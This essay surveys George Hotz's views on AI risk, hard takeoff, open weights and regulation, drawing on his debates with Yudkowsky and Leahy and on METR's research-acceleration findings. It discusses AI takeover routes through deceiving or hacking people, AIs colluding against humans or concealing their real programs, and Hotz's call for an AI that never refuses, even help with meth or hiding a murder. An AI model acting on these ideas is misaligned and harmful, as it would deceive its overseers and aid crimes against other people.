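# George Hotz on AI risk, open source and accelerationism

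## Who George Hotz is and where he has stated his views

George Hotz, born in New Jersey in 1989, is an American programmer and entrepreneur known online as geohot. He became famous as a teenager for breaking the locks on Apple's iPhone, later founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, and now runs tiny corp, which makes software and computers for neural networks. He has argued about the risks of artificial intelligence on podcasts, in public debates and on a blog. He thinks, roughly, that people should build AI quickly, publish it openly and own it individually, and that the main danger comes from the people who control it. Parts of this position changed during 2026, so the date of a statement matters when interpreting his views.

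### From unlocking phones to selling computers

In August 2007, at seventeen, Hotz became the first person on record to remove the SIM lock that tied the iPhone to one carrier. He traded one of his unlocked phones for a Nissan sports car and three more iPhones. Over the next three years he released several "jailbreaks", tools that remove Apple's limits on what iPhone owners can install. In December 2009 he announced that he would try to break into Sony's PlayStation 3, and the next month he released a first method for doing it. In January 2011 he posted on his website the private key Sony used to protect the console against piracy. Sony sued him nine days later, and they settled that April on the condition that he never hack a Sony product again. In June 2014 he published a tool that gave owners of many Android phones full control of their devices with one click.

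With each of these exploits, Hotz let buyers decide what their devices could do, a decision the manufacturers had kept for themselves. His later views on AI follow much the same pattern.

In his 2026 blog post *I love LLMs, I hate hype*, Hotz dates his hacking to 2007 to 2014 and counts everything since as work on AI. He founded comma.ai in September 2015, after half a year at an AI startup. The company sells a device that drivers fit to their own cars. It keeps the car in its lane and checks that the driver is watching the road. In October 2016 the US road-safety regulator asked whether the first version met federal standards, and comma.ai cancelled it before it reached customers. A month later the company released the driving software, openpilot, as open source. By 2025 openpilot worked with more than 300 vehicle models. Hotz gave up the day-to-day leadership in October 2022 but stayed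 on the board, and he continued to work on the company in some form until November 2025.

Hotz founded tiny corp in November 2022, and it raised $5.1 million the following May. His slide deck *the tiny corp* compares one Nvidia A100 chip, at $10,450 or more, with ten AMD gaming cards that cost $9,990 in total and on paper perform about four times as many calculations per second. Software holds the AMD cards back. PyTorch, the standard framework for building neural networks, requires a chip maker to support at least 250 basic operations, and outside developers focus on making things work on Nvidia's chips because Nvidia dominates the market. Hotz's answer is tinygrad, a far simpler framework that he wants to run on any chip. The deck's slogan, "We will commoditize the petaflop", means turning computing power into a good that buyers choose on price alone.

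### What he stands to gain

Hotz's company, tiny corp, makes money when people run AI on their own machines. Its main product is the tinybox, a computer for neural networks that fits on or beside a desk. Udinmwen (2026), in *Tinybox pairs an older 32-core EPYC processor with DDR4 memory*, described an $11,000 version that October. A month later, a $60,000 version sold out in three days, according to Amir (2026) in *Tiny Corp's refurbished MI300X tinybox packs 768GB of HBM*. Phoronix's *Tiny Corp Begins Accepting Pre-Orders For Their $10M Exabox* reports that the company has also opened pre-orders for a machine priced at around $10 million.

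The product closest to his politics is the $30,000 tinybox Red Kimi, which TechRadar covered on 5 November 2026 in *Tiny's new AI workstation is anything but*. Tiny corp designed it to run Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and advertised it as "frontier models at home". Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes. The machine's four graphics cards can hold about 8% of that, and the rest sits on sixteen solid-state drives. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), the machine has to read at least 55 gigabytes of the model. The drives deliver 238 gigabytes a second, so reading all of that from them would limit the machine to about four tokens a second. Tiny corp claims forty. TechRadar calculated that the machine could reach that speed only if the cards' own memory already held nearly all the data needed for each token, and noted that nobody outside the company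 had tested the figure.

Tiny corp also depends on other companies publishing their models. If developers stopped doing so, or governments forbade it, the Red Kimi would have no new models to run. A licensing scheme for graphics cards would affect parts used in every tinybox. Hotz opposes both kinds of rule, and he would lose money under either.

That does not settle whether his arguments are sound. There is also decent evidence that the conviction came before the business. He was unlocking other companies' devices fifteen years before tiny corp existed, and comma.ai published openpilot six years before. Hotz himself likes to point to his opponents' self-interest. In *I love LLMs, I hate hype* he wrote that the case against open source comes from "a fear of commodification" among the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The labs do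 have that interest, but their warnings could still be correct, and so could his arguments.

### The terms he uses

A model has *open weights*, as Kimi K3 does, when its developer publishes the trained numbers that make it up, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A *local model* runs on hardware its user owns, such as Kimi K3 on the user's own tinybox. ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI can change or withdraw them.

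*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. For example, a model might discover a cheaper way to train models, and a successor trained that way might discover a method the first model would have missed. In *My Empire of Dirt* (2026), Hotz predicted that RSI would be followed by an economy in which AI agents work with one another and create all the demand themselves, with humans excluded.

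A *hard takeoff* is a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days or months, too fast for anyone to respond. For example, a laboratory's model might be as good as one competent engineer on the first of March and better than all the world's engineers together by the end of the month. Recursive self-improvement could cause a hard takeoff, but it wouldn't necessarily, since each round of improvement might take years. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which gave the subject its other name, "foom".

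A *singleton* is a single actor, human or machine, too powerful for anyone to oppose, such as a government whose AI could switch off every other country's weapons. Hotz usually has a company in mind. In *My Empire of Dirt* he called the singleton "the ideology of Anthropic", though the company does not describe itself that way. He added that such a system would soon have no use for Anthropic's own leaders.

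*Alignment* is the word that causes most confusion, because Hotz and a safety researcher may both say they want aligned AI but want opposite things. In general use, it means making an AI pursue the intended goals, which leaves open whose intentions count. For Hotz, only the owner's do. One of his examples, from *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), is a Kindle that Amazon sold at a discount because it displays ads. The owner plugs it into a computer and tells the AI to break in and remove the ads. An AI that obeys is aligned in Hotz's sense, even if Amazon objects. A developer that had trained its model to refuse such requests would consider the model aligned when it refused.

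### An early believer

Hotz once expected the sudden takeover he now doubts. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026) he recalled finding Yudkowsky's web page on the singularity, the point past which machine intelligence makes the future unpredictable, when he was 15, which would have been in 2004 or 2005. The thought that machines would surpass him at everything depressed him badly, and he began cutting school and failing classes. In July 2026 he described the episode more lightly, saying he had read Yudkowsky and concluded that recursive self-improvement and a hard takeoff were coming.

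Hotz still held some of that outlook when he started comma.ai. USENIX, a computing association, published a speaker biography of him for its 2016 Enigma security conference. It calls AI "the last problem humanity will ever have to solve" and reports that Hotz thinks "we have about 19 years left on this planet". Speakers often write these biographies themselves, sometimes jokingly, but this one suggests that he had not yet stopped worrying.

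In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, an attack on a scenario about the future of AI, Hotz credited shipping hardware with changing his mind. Comma.ai makes a product about as complicated as a mobile phone, and he found that suppliers send the wrong part or a chip warps in the oven, problems that cleverness does not fix. The timing fits, since the biography dates from the company's beginnings and by August 2023 he was writing that there would be no hard takeoff.

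Four months later, in *My Empire of Dirt*, Hotz gave another reason for not having believed in AI doom. He wrote that it was "because I thought more of people", meaning he had assumed that nobody capable of building a dangerous superintelligence would be foolish enough to try. The two explanations are compatible, because one concerns how fast AI could take over and the other whether anyone would set out to build such a thing. But Hotz recalled each one in a polemic, and each suits its target. In the July post he mocks theorists who have never built anything, and in the November post he condemns a company that is building something. The hardware explanation has better support, since he was already talking in 2023 about how hard it is to make chips and self-reproducing machines.

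### How far to trust the record

Hotz's views on AI are scattered across spoken remarks and blog posts, which vary a good deal in quality. He has never set them out in a book or formal paper.

Lex Fridman, a podcast host with a background in research on self-driving cars, has interviewed Hotz three times. The first conversation, in 2019, was mostly about cars. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *George Hotz* is a transcript of the second, from 2020. It has no speaker labels and many errors, such as "touring machines" for Turing machines. The remark that the IQ required to destroy the world falls by a point every year follows the garbled words "it was good to tell you, as you'd ask". Yudkowsky has a well-known line that means nearly the same thing, and the garbled words may contain a mistranscription of his name, in which case Hotz was quoting him. The transcript is good enough for the gist of the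 conversation, but not for Hotz's exact words.

The third interview, no. 387, from June 2023, contains most of the material on AI safety. People made this transcript and warn that it may contain errors, but its timestamps link to the video, so anyone can check a quotation. Quoting only Hotz's first answer on whether AI will kill everyone would give readers the opposite of his view. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, Fridman asks whether he agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will almost surely do so, and Hotz answers "Yes, but maybe for a different reason." Three minutes later he says that AI will kill "everything we call society today" but not the human species, which he thinks is incredibly hard to wipe out.

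He also spent years programming live on the streaming site Twitch, talking as he worked. These streams are the weakest source for his views, and Hotz has more or less said so. In 2023 he joked to Fridman about how little he remembered of what he had said on them. In *Punk, or why I don't stream anymore* (3 May 2026), he explained why he had stopped. He wrote that spectacle had killed the hacker culture he grew up in, because people could now consume it, and feel a version of what he felt, without taking part. The effect on him was just as bad, because the streams were "no longer any truthful reflection of self" and instead showed what he predicted the audience wanted. This pressure did not necessarily make any particular statement false, and it also applies to podcasts and debates, which have audiences too.

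In 2023 he debated two prominent critics, Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture. In a debate, an informed opponent can challenge a claim on the spot, but people under pressure also say things they would not write down.

Hotz's blog, "the singularity is nearer", is the best source for what he thinks at a given time. He writes it himself, dates every post, and often links back to earlier ones. In the footer, he describes it as a home for "poorly researched ideas that I find myself repeating a lot anyway". The repetition suggests he means what he writes, but the admission about research means that his factual claims need support from elsewhere. Much of the blog is written to provoke. In the July post on AI 2040, the owner of a perfectly obedient AI asks it for help with cooking drugs and covering up a murder. The scenes are comedy, but they illustrate a principle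 Hotz states without irony, that the AI should never refuse its owner.

Hotz's posts also change direction, sometimes quickly. In May 2026 he wrote in the post on streaming that the world wars belonged to the Industrial Revolution and would not recur in the new conflict over information. By 17 November he was predicting that the race for recursive self-improvement would end in World War III, without noting the change. He does sometimes acknowledge corrections. In July he conceded that a May post about models being unable to program had been "a little harsh".

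His main statements, in order:

- 2020, second Fridman interview: intelligent civilizations probably existed elsewhere in the universe and destroyed themselves.
- June 2023, third Fridman interview: the danger is other humans using the machine to manipulate people; superintelligence will arrive long before machines that can survive and reproduce without civilization.
- 2023, debates with Leahy and Yudkowsky.
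- 10 August 2023, blog: there will be no hard takeoff.
- 19 February 2025, blog: AI will create a great deal of value, but the companies building it will not capture it.
- 11 July 2026, blog: AI should run locally and obey its owner; an international body controlling AI would amount to world government.
- 12 July 2026, blog: he is "giddy" about AI and owes its progress mostly to better computers, not to the frontier labs.
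- 17 November 2026, blog: the attempt to build a singleton will probably not end humanity but will lead to war.
- 30 November 2026, blog: he takes AI safety more seriously than before, and would support a pause if it did not centralize power.

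## Why he doubts a sudden AI takeover

Hotz accepts that machines will one day surpass people, but he doubts it will happen suddenly. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (11 July 2026), he called machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, "probably the successor species to humanity" in the long term. A hard takeoff would have to change a great deal of the physical world within days or months, and he thinks the physical world limits how fast that can happen, however clever the software is.

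### The physical bottleneck

Hotz attacks the scenario's policy proposals in half of that post and makes a short argument about bottlenecks in the rest. He writes that intelligence is "just the current bottleneck for a few things". More of it would speed those things up until the next slowest step set the pace. In manufacturing, that would happen soon. A chip takes three months to pass through a factory, and people are "barely in the loop", so replacing them with faster thinkers would save almost no time. Parts sent from China by sea take three weeks. Hotz also asks about barnacles in response to the scenario's picture of a data center in the ocean.

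An AI could skip these steps if it discovered new physics. In the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a computer does this by finding a "correlation effect", a quantum trick for rearranging matter. Hotz said no such effect exists. He concluded that "you cannot take over the world with tokens", since a language model produces tokens and tokens cannot turn lead into gold.

The delays are real, but they support his conclusion less than he suggests. A factory that takes three months to make one chip is making many others at the same time, and a better design reaches all of them after the same wait. A three-month delay is also compatible with a hard takeoff. The years it takes to build a new chip factory would have been a better example.

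A larger problem with the argument is that an AI might not need to grow to take over. Slow factories would stop it from quickly multiplying the hardware it runs on, but the chips, power stations and boats already exist, and people already operate them. An AI could pay those people, deceive them or break into their computers, all by producing tokens. Coup leaders similarly get the existing army to obey them instead of raising a new one.

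The argument works much better against an AI that kills everyone at once. Hotz argued against that scenario in his June 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that every living thing can reproduce without a repair shop, whereas a robot needs microchips and doesn't carry a chip factory. When Fridman suggested a 3D printer that prints robots, Hotz asked how it would dope and etch the silicon, which means adding the impurities and cutting the patterns that make a chip work. He concluded that after an AI apocalypse the AIs would probably die out too. An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and working, at least until robots can replace them, but it could still take control from them.

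### His arithmetic of slow growth

In August 2023 Hotz put numbers on how gradual he expected the change to be. By his estimate in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), all the world's machines together performed 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is 10²¹ calculations a second), and all human brains did the equivalent of 160,000. Machines therefore had to grow 80,000-fold, which is about 16 doublings. Chip makers were adding 0.5 zettaflops a year, so he put the doubling time at four years. That makes roughly 65 years until the machines catch up. (If the stock grows by a quarter every year, it actually doubles in just over three years, and the wait falls to about 50.)

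He then compared those four years with the 35 years the human population took to double at its fastest, and said the machines were doubling about ten times faster. The world economy doubles in about 23 years. He reasoned that this would fall to about two years as machines took over its work, which "doesn't sound like doom, that sounds awesome".

The estimate depends heavily on the figure for the brain, about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for each person, which nobody knows well. If it were a hundred times lower, nearly seven of the sixteen doublings would disappear. The estimate also counts only hardware. A program that does the same work with a tenth of the calculations has the same effect as ten times as many chips, or more than three doublings, without any new chips being built.

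### The debate with Yudkowsky

Hotz debated Yudkowsky for about 90 minutes on YouTube on 15 August 2023, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderating. He began by accepting that recursive self-improvement is possible and that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. But he denied that an AI could improve itself explosively inside a server farm and then kill everyone with diamond nanobots, microscopic machines that Yudkowsky has suggested as one possible weapon. Hotz called that scenario an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence.

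Yudkowsky replied that catastrophe requires only a large enough gap between what AIs and people can do, however long that gap takes to open. Hotz kept returning to timing. He said that people would need the date to know when to shut AI down, that politicians would reasonably want to know whether they had one year or a thousand, and that a slow approach would leave time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky laughed at the last point, saying he had seen the people working on alignment and they were not going to solve it. He thought the endpoint was much easier to predict than the date. Several times Hotz said they agreed there would be no sudden takeoff, and Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he still disagreed but his case did not depend on a sudden takeoff.

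Hotz's forecast was unclear. He said there would be no superintelligence within ten years, but also that AI might surpass humans at every task in that time, including manipulation and the design of AI. The two statements are consistent only if superintelligence means something well beyond the best human at every task. In the forum post *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer accuses him of reasoning that the date must be decades away because nobody knows it. That is a fair criticism of much of what he said on stage, though he did offer the sixteen doublings the next day.

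His numbers don't make slow growth safe, however. Hotz suggested that AIs seeking matter would go for easier targets, such as Jupiter, before they came for him. Patel asked why they wouldn't come for him afterwards. Hotz answered that this would be slow and a problem for future generations, and Yudkowsky said that exponential growth doesn't work like that. An economy that doubles every two years, the rate Hotz called awesome, grows about a thousandfold in twenty years and a millionfold in forty, within the lifetimes of many people alive at the start.

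Yudkowsky also criticized the comparison of total computing power. He accepted that humanity had more but said people combine theirs badly. They discussed a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who voted on their moves over the internet. Hotz thought the team would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky replied that no number of people could beat the chess program Stockfish 15, however much they practiced. In his post, Hotz called the question of whether people or machines work together better "a wash", which assumes an answer to the point in dispute.

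Hotz and Yudkowsky argued about nanobots without making progress. Hotz called self-replicating machines a pipe dream, and Yudkowsky cited bacteria as a counterexample. The example matters for the bottleneck argument, since some bacteria double in under an hour without a factory or any new physics. Hotz's better reply is that designing a self-replicating machine is a very hard search problem. The next day he compared it to guessing an AES encryption key, which he expected even a superintelligence to fail to do. But cipher designers try to remove every pattern that could shorten the search, whereas no one has removed such patterns from nature. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded because there were patterns to find. Hotz objected that AlphaFold had learned from existing data, and Yudkowsky pointed out that it had needed no new experiments.

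Hotz also thinks the brain is close to the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information, so evolution has left little room for anything more efficient. His own figures contradict this. At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts could in principle erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Hotz credits it with 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Even if each calculation erased a thousand bits, the brain would be using over 300 times the minimum energy. Yudkowsky put the gap at about a millionfold.

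### Would AIs cooperate against humans?

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AIs to make deals with one another and leave humans out. He compared people to planets, helpful AIs to moons and other AIs to suns, and said no number of planets and moons could outweigh the suns. Hotz asked why humans would be on one side and machines on the other, when humans fight wars among themselves. Late in the debate, Hotz said the crux was whether such AIs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

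Suppose two AIs, A and B, have promised not to attack each other's data centers. Each decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep the promise or attack. The table shows A's gain first, then B's.

| | B keeps the promise | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the promise, A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping it too. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the promise. A does better by attacking in either case, and so does B, so both attack and get 1, although each would get 3 if both kept the promise. In his post the next day, Hotz was "99% sure" that two complex systems in the real world, with limited time, cannot avoid this outcome. Yudkowsky thinks they would have every reason to avoid it and would be clever enough to do so.

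One proposed solution is for each program to read the other's source code before it chooses. In the simplest version, each AI hands its decision to a program that keeps the promise if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and attacks otherwise. Two copies get 3 each. If B substitutes a program that always attacks, A's program finds the difference and attacks too, so B gets 1 instead of 3.

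Peace that requires programs to be exact copies is fragile, since one changed comma would start a war. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, therefore studied "modal agents", which look for proofs. One such program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two of these programs will cooperate, rather than wait for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if a system can prove "a proof of this statement would make it true", then it can prove the statement. A proof of the statement "both programs cooperate" would cause both to cooperate, making the statement true. So the proof exists, and both programs can find it.

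Hotz knew of this work and was unimpressed. He wrote that it covers a special class of programs, and that he expects AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices", huge arrays of numbers about which nobody can prove similar results. He added that source code is the last thing he would show someone he was negotiating with.

One commenter on the forum post *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate* suggested that the AIs could keep their own code secret and send simple negotiating programs to a neutral arena, which would reveal only the verdict. Another replied that nothing would force anyone to respect the verdict. An AI could send a negotiating program that contained nothing about its real plans, collect the concessions and attack later. Sharing code has the same problem, because an AI can show one program and run another.

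Special hardware might help. A phone has a separate processor that signs messages with a key the rest of the phone can't read, and a similar part could certify which model a computer is running. But both AIs would have to trust whoever made the part. One commenter proposed a timing test in which A sends B a program that takes 10 seconds on a genuine chip and at least 20 on any known simulation of one. An answer after 10.5 seconds suggests that the chip is real, unless B has secretly had faster chips made.

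Hotz has the stronger argument about proofs, since nobody has shown how two systems like today's models could verify each other in this way. But people cooperate all the time without proofs, mostly because they expect to meet again, so the lack of proofs isn't enough to support his conclusion. In the example above, an AI that breaks its promise gains 2 once, then loses 2 in every later round if the other never trusts it again. It does at least as well by keeping its promise whenever the chance of another round is at least one half. This doesn't apply to an attack that destroys the other side, because there are no later rounds.

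It is also unclear why fighting among AIs would be good for people. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* points out that AIs that fail to cooperate with one another won't necessarily be friendly to humans. Hotz's hope requires people to play the AIs off against each other, but the smarter party is usually the one who manipulates the others. Yudkowsky compared this hope to a perpetual motion machine, in which adding gears only makes the flaw harder to see. He said that adding AIs does not help if none of them wants humans to flourish.

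A defender of Hotz in the other discussion answered that an AI doesn't need to want anything of the sort to be useful. People could have it design a chip without telling it that the chip would steer drones against an escaped AI. Someone replied that a clever enough AI would build a hidden radio into every chip as a precaution.

### The dangers he granted in 2023

Two months before the debate, Fridman asked Hotz how the human species might end. His first answer was wireheading. The word comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire, and Hotz used it for people amusing themselves to death. He imagined everyone staring at an infinite TikTok and forgetting to eat, or no longer having children. He compared this to the film in David Foster Wallace's novel *Infinite Jest*, whose viewers will saw off a finger to see it again. He thought one fixed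 film would not hold a human brain, but a model that kept generating new material might. He said today's videos have about one humanity's worth of intelligence behind them, and "once that generation is being done by a hundred humanities, you're done".

He also said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons because people have more reason to use it. Most conquerors want land and obedient people, but a country that wins a nuclear war gets irradiated rubble. He compared nuclear weapons to a big red button that nobody has much reason to press. He called AI a "little red button" and expected someone to press it because it is useful for domination. He expected some people to survive and rebuild as something like the Amish, with strong taboos against technology.

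These dangers are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can take over the world with tokens. Endless video feeds and propaganda both consist of tokens. Hotz told Fridman that a sufficiently intelligent agent "will be able to completely manipulate you", and such manipulation doesn't require a three-month wait for a chip. He says people would do the manipulating, but even if they would be the ones to take power, that wouldn't show how quickly they could take it.

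### What changed in November 2026

In July 2026, Hotz was still sure that AI would not suddenly change everything. In *I love LLMs, I hate hype*, he mocked the idea of a flash of light in the sky after which everything is different, and wrote, "I'll bet you everything I have that this doesn't happen." At the time, he thought coding models gave him "some boost".

By 30 November, when he published *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, AI models were outperforming him at programming. He had given several models the first week's assignment from 10-411, a course on compilers for machine learning according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*越狱iPhone第一人霍兹：多款AI模型编程能力已超过我*, 2026). OpenAI's Astra 6.2 was the only one to pass every hidden test, and its code was a third as long as that of Kimi, Opus or GLM. Google's Gemini Neon became the first model to write better GPU kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic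 on a graphics card) than he does. He also had Anthropic's Fable 5.2 direct a group of Opus models in building a server on tinygrad, and the result performed better than anything he could have written in a reasonable time.

凤凰网 notes that these were his own tests, not independent benchmarks. But he is a good judge of kernels, since tinygrad is built to produce fast ones, and he had no commercial reason to praise three closed models. Kernels also matter to the takeoff question because a faster one makes the next model cheaper to train, so Gemini Neon was outperforming him at a part of AI research.

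In the same post he withdrew his earlier view that progress would level off. Around the time of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8, he had reasoned that models learn from mostly mediocre data and so must be mediocre themselves. "In retrospect, that was dumb," he wrote. He now expects developers to fix their reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards for succeeding. He also sees a lot of room for models to learn from less data, as the brain does. He had already raised the need for better environments in 2023, when he complained to Fridman that ChatGPT's rap lyrics read like YouTube comments and said that predicting text would never produce general intelligence without "RL in fancy environments".

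The most important change for his argument concerns software. He wrote that a lot of software is extremely inefficient, so there is "a bit of a powder keg" in what current hardware could do with "God tier software". His 2023 arithmetic left out software efficiency. At the rate of hardware growth he used there, making software ten times as efficient would bring the equivalent of 13 years of growth at once on existing hardware, and a thousandfold gain would bring 40.

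He now prays that nobody gets a "decisive advantage where they think they can wipe everyone else out". He thinks this is unlikely, "but it's not 0". He even allows for disruption in 2027 on the scale of COVID if AI favors attackers over defenders online for a while.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had published better evidence than his own tests that month, after spending eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck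 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

These findings undermine the argument that slow chip production means slow AI progress. If research can speed up by this much without a matching increase in computing power, the three months in the chip factory do not determine how fast AI improves. This agrees with researcher Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which a commenter on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* summarizes as predicting that AI will probably contribute to AI research somewhat before it contributes much to the rest of the economy.

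A doubled pace means two years of progress in one, which is still far from a hard takeoff. It remains an open question whether the speed-up will cause further speed-ups. METR's evidence and Hotz's also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, where hidden tests, kernel speeds and server benchmarks show immediately whether a model has succeeded. Work on a chip that warps in the oven gives much slower and less clear feedback, and neither set of results shows AI improving quickly at that kind of work.

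METR published a second document the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Hotz had offered his bet three days earlier.

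## Why he wants open weights and opposes AI regulation

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2023, Hotz compared a future in which a small trusted group controls powerful AI with one in which everybody has it. He found AI frightening either way but was "much less scared of the second future than the first". He argues partly from the balance of power between people who own AI, and partly from the loyalty he expects of a machine in his own house. He also distrusts the motives of companies that warn against open models. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

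### Good guys with AI

Fridman worried that a model without safeguards would help people who mean harm but lack the skill to do it. Hotz replied that the remedy would be "intelligence control", reserving intelligence for good people, and called this idea horrifying. He said he "kind of" believes that the best defense against a bad guy with a gun is a good guy with a gun, and really believes the same about intelligence.

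Hotz wants everybody to have AI for two reasons. He thinks good people outnumber bad ones, so if everybody has AI, most of its owners will be good. If only a small group has it, that group might be the wrong one, and he thinks it probably would be, since bad people tend to get power. He also thinks AI can defend against AI, while a nuclear weapon can't stop another nuclear weapon. For example, if an intelligence agency sent a thousand bots to change his mind, an AI on his own computer could recognize the propaganda and filter it out.

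Having more good people than bad is enough only if the defense is nearly perfect. Suppose ten million people own a capable model and one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, wants to cause mass harm. If defenders stop 99% of the attempts, about one succeeds. Nobody would notice if that attempt were spam, but if it were an engineered virus, the other owners' good intentions would do little to limit the harm.

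Hotz knows that his case depends on this. When he debated Connor Leahy later in 2023, he said that encryption favors the defender and nuclear bombs favor the attacker, but that with AI "it's unclear". He also said that a weaker intelligence can never stand up to a stronger one. By that rule, his propaganda filter would protect him from spammers but not from the organizations he fears most, because a government or a frontier lab can run a much stronger AI than he can at home.

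Hotz told Fridman that a lab could reasonably keep its weights closed because they are its product, though it would be polite to publish architectures and fundamental breakthroughs. But he was angry that OpenAI cited safety as a reason not to disclose even the size of GPT-4. He said he could respect the view that nobody should have AI, but not the view that only trusted authorities should.

### The "51 percent attack"

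Hotz opened the debate with Leahy by describing "chicken man", the owner of a chicken farm. Chicken man rules many chickens because he is smarter than them, and Hotz did not want to be a chicken. He said he was afraid of a person or small group having a superintelligence when he did not have one, rather than of superintelligence itself.

Leahy had proposed a temporary limit on the number of calculations anyone could use to train a model. Hotz instead wanted to limit each organization's share of the world's computing power, to prevent what he called a "51 percent attack on compute". The term comes from cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, where computers compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared record. When two versions conflict, the network accepts the one with more computing work behind it. Someone with over half the network's computing power can eventually outpace everyone else combined.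 They could pay for a car, drive it away, and then publish a version of the record that omits the payment.

In 2023, Hotz told Leahy he would support regulation to stop any organization from acquiring 51% of the world's compute, and suggested that the cap might be as low as 20%. He firmly rejected a cap on the total number of calculations.

The comparison with Bitcoin is loose, because Bitcoin's rules give the majority its power and AI has no such rule. A lab with 30% of the chips and a much better training method might beat rivals with the other 70%. Leahy, who had trained very large models, said some developers have big advantages in software. Hotz answered, "Maybe we should force it to be open source", which goes well beyond what he had told Fridman.

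To enforce a percentage cap, someone would also have to know roughly how many chips exist and who has them. Otherwise no one could tell whether a company held 19% of the world's compute or 21%. Hotz did not say who would keep this count.

### Leahy's dangerous algorithm

Leahy asked what they should do if they discovered, in a basement, an algorithm that could be used to break the world. Hotz said he would post it on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. If they tried to keep it secret, he said, federal agents would come to the door and take it, and the worst people would end up with it. He also doubted that any algorithm would give its owner more than about a tenfold advantage, which he thought was too little to upset the balance of power.

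Leahy pointed out that publication would also give the algorithm to people who want humanity dead, and Hotz agreed. He compared it to Signal, an encrypted messaging app that terrorists use but both men consider a good thing. Leahy asked which was more likely to kill us, the government with a monopoly on the algorithm or a few death cultists who got hold of it. Hotz, still arguing for publication, said the government was more likely to kill everyone but conceded that the cultists were more likely to kill "a large majority of us".

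Leahy then imagined a universe-destroying weapon that anyone could build from pliers and duct tape and no one could defend against. Hotz said in such a world we would be dead whatever we did. Leahy thought some of those worlds might survive if people agreed not to build the weapon and enforced the agreement. Hotz replied that this would take "some unbelievable degree of tyranny and I'd rather die".

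Leahy has the stronger argument here. Hotz assumes that restrictions would either fail or require tyranny, which is the point in dispute. Governments have kept highly enriched uranium out of private hands for some eighty years, and most people have never noticed. AI is harder to restrict because its ingredients are useful for almost everything, but how burdensome the restrictions would be is a practical question. Hotz prefers death to tyranny, but he can't make that choice for everyone else.

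### An AI that never refuses

In a July 2026 post on the geohot blog, Hotz called his alternative to regulation "Plan L, for local". Under Plan L, your AI runs on your own hardware, always works on your behalf and "never refuses a request".

His best example is booking a hotel. He wants an assistant that gets past the pop-ups and resort fees and finds the best price, not one whose maker has a partnership with hotels.com. Suppose one hotel charges $180 for a room and pays the assistant's maker a 15% commission, while another nearby charges $150 for an equally good room and pays no commission. If the assistant recommends the first room, its maker earns $27 and the traveler loses $30 without learning about the second. The company could also introduce such a commission after the traveler has come to trust the assistant, whereas nobody can remotely make that change to a model on the traveler's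 own computer.

But owning the computer isn't enough to make the AI loyal, because a downloaded model still has the habits its developer trained into it. To change them, the owner needs open weights and some skill. In 2023 Leahy asked whether Hotz could take an open model and make it impossible to trick into breaking its rules. Hotz said no, but added that this was about whether someone could exploit the model, not whose side it was on. The distinction is fair, since a loyal assistant can still be tricked. But if a hotel's website tricked the assistant, the traveler would still overpay.

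Hotz then applied the principle to crime. In his examples, the AI disables the drunk-driving detector in its owner's car, orders equipment for making meth, and advises a man who has just killed his wife on how not to get caught. Hotz tried the last request on ChatGPT. It was not very helpful, so he concluded that it had failed "a real AI alignment test". He compared a refusal to a gun that talks back when its owner pulls the trigger.

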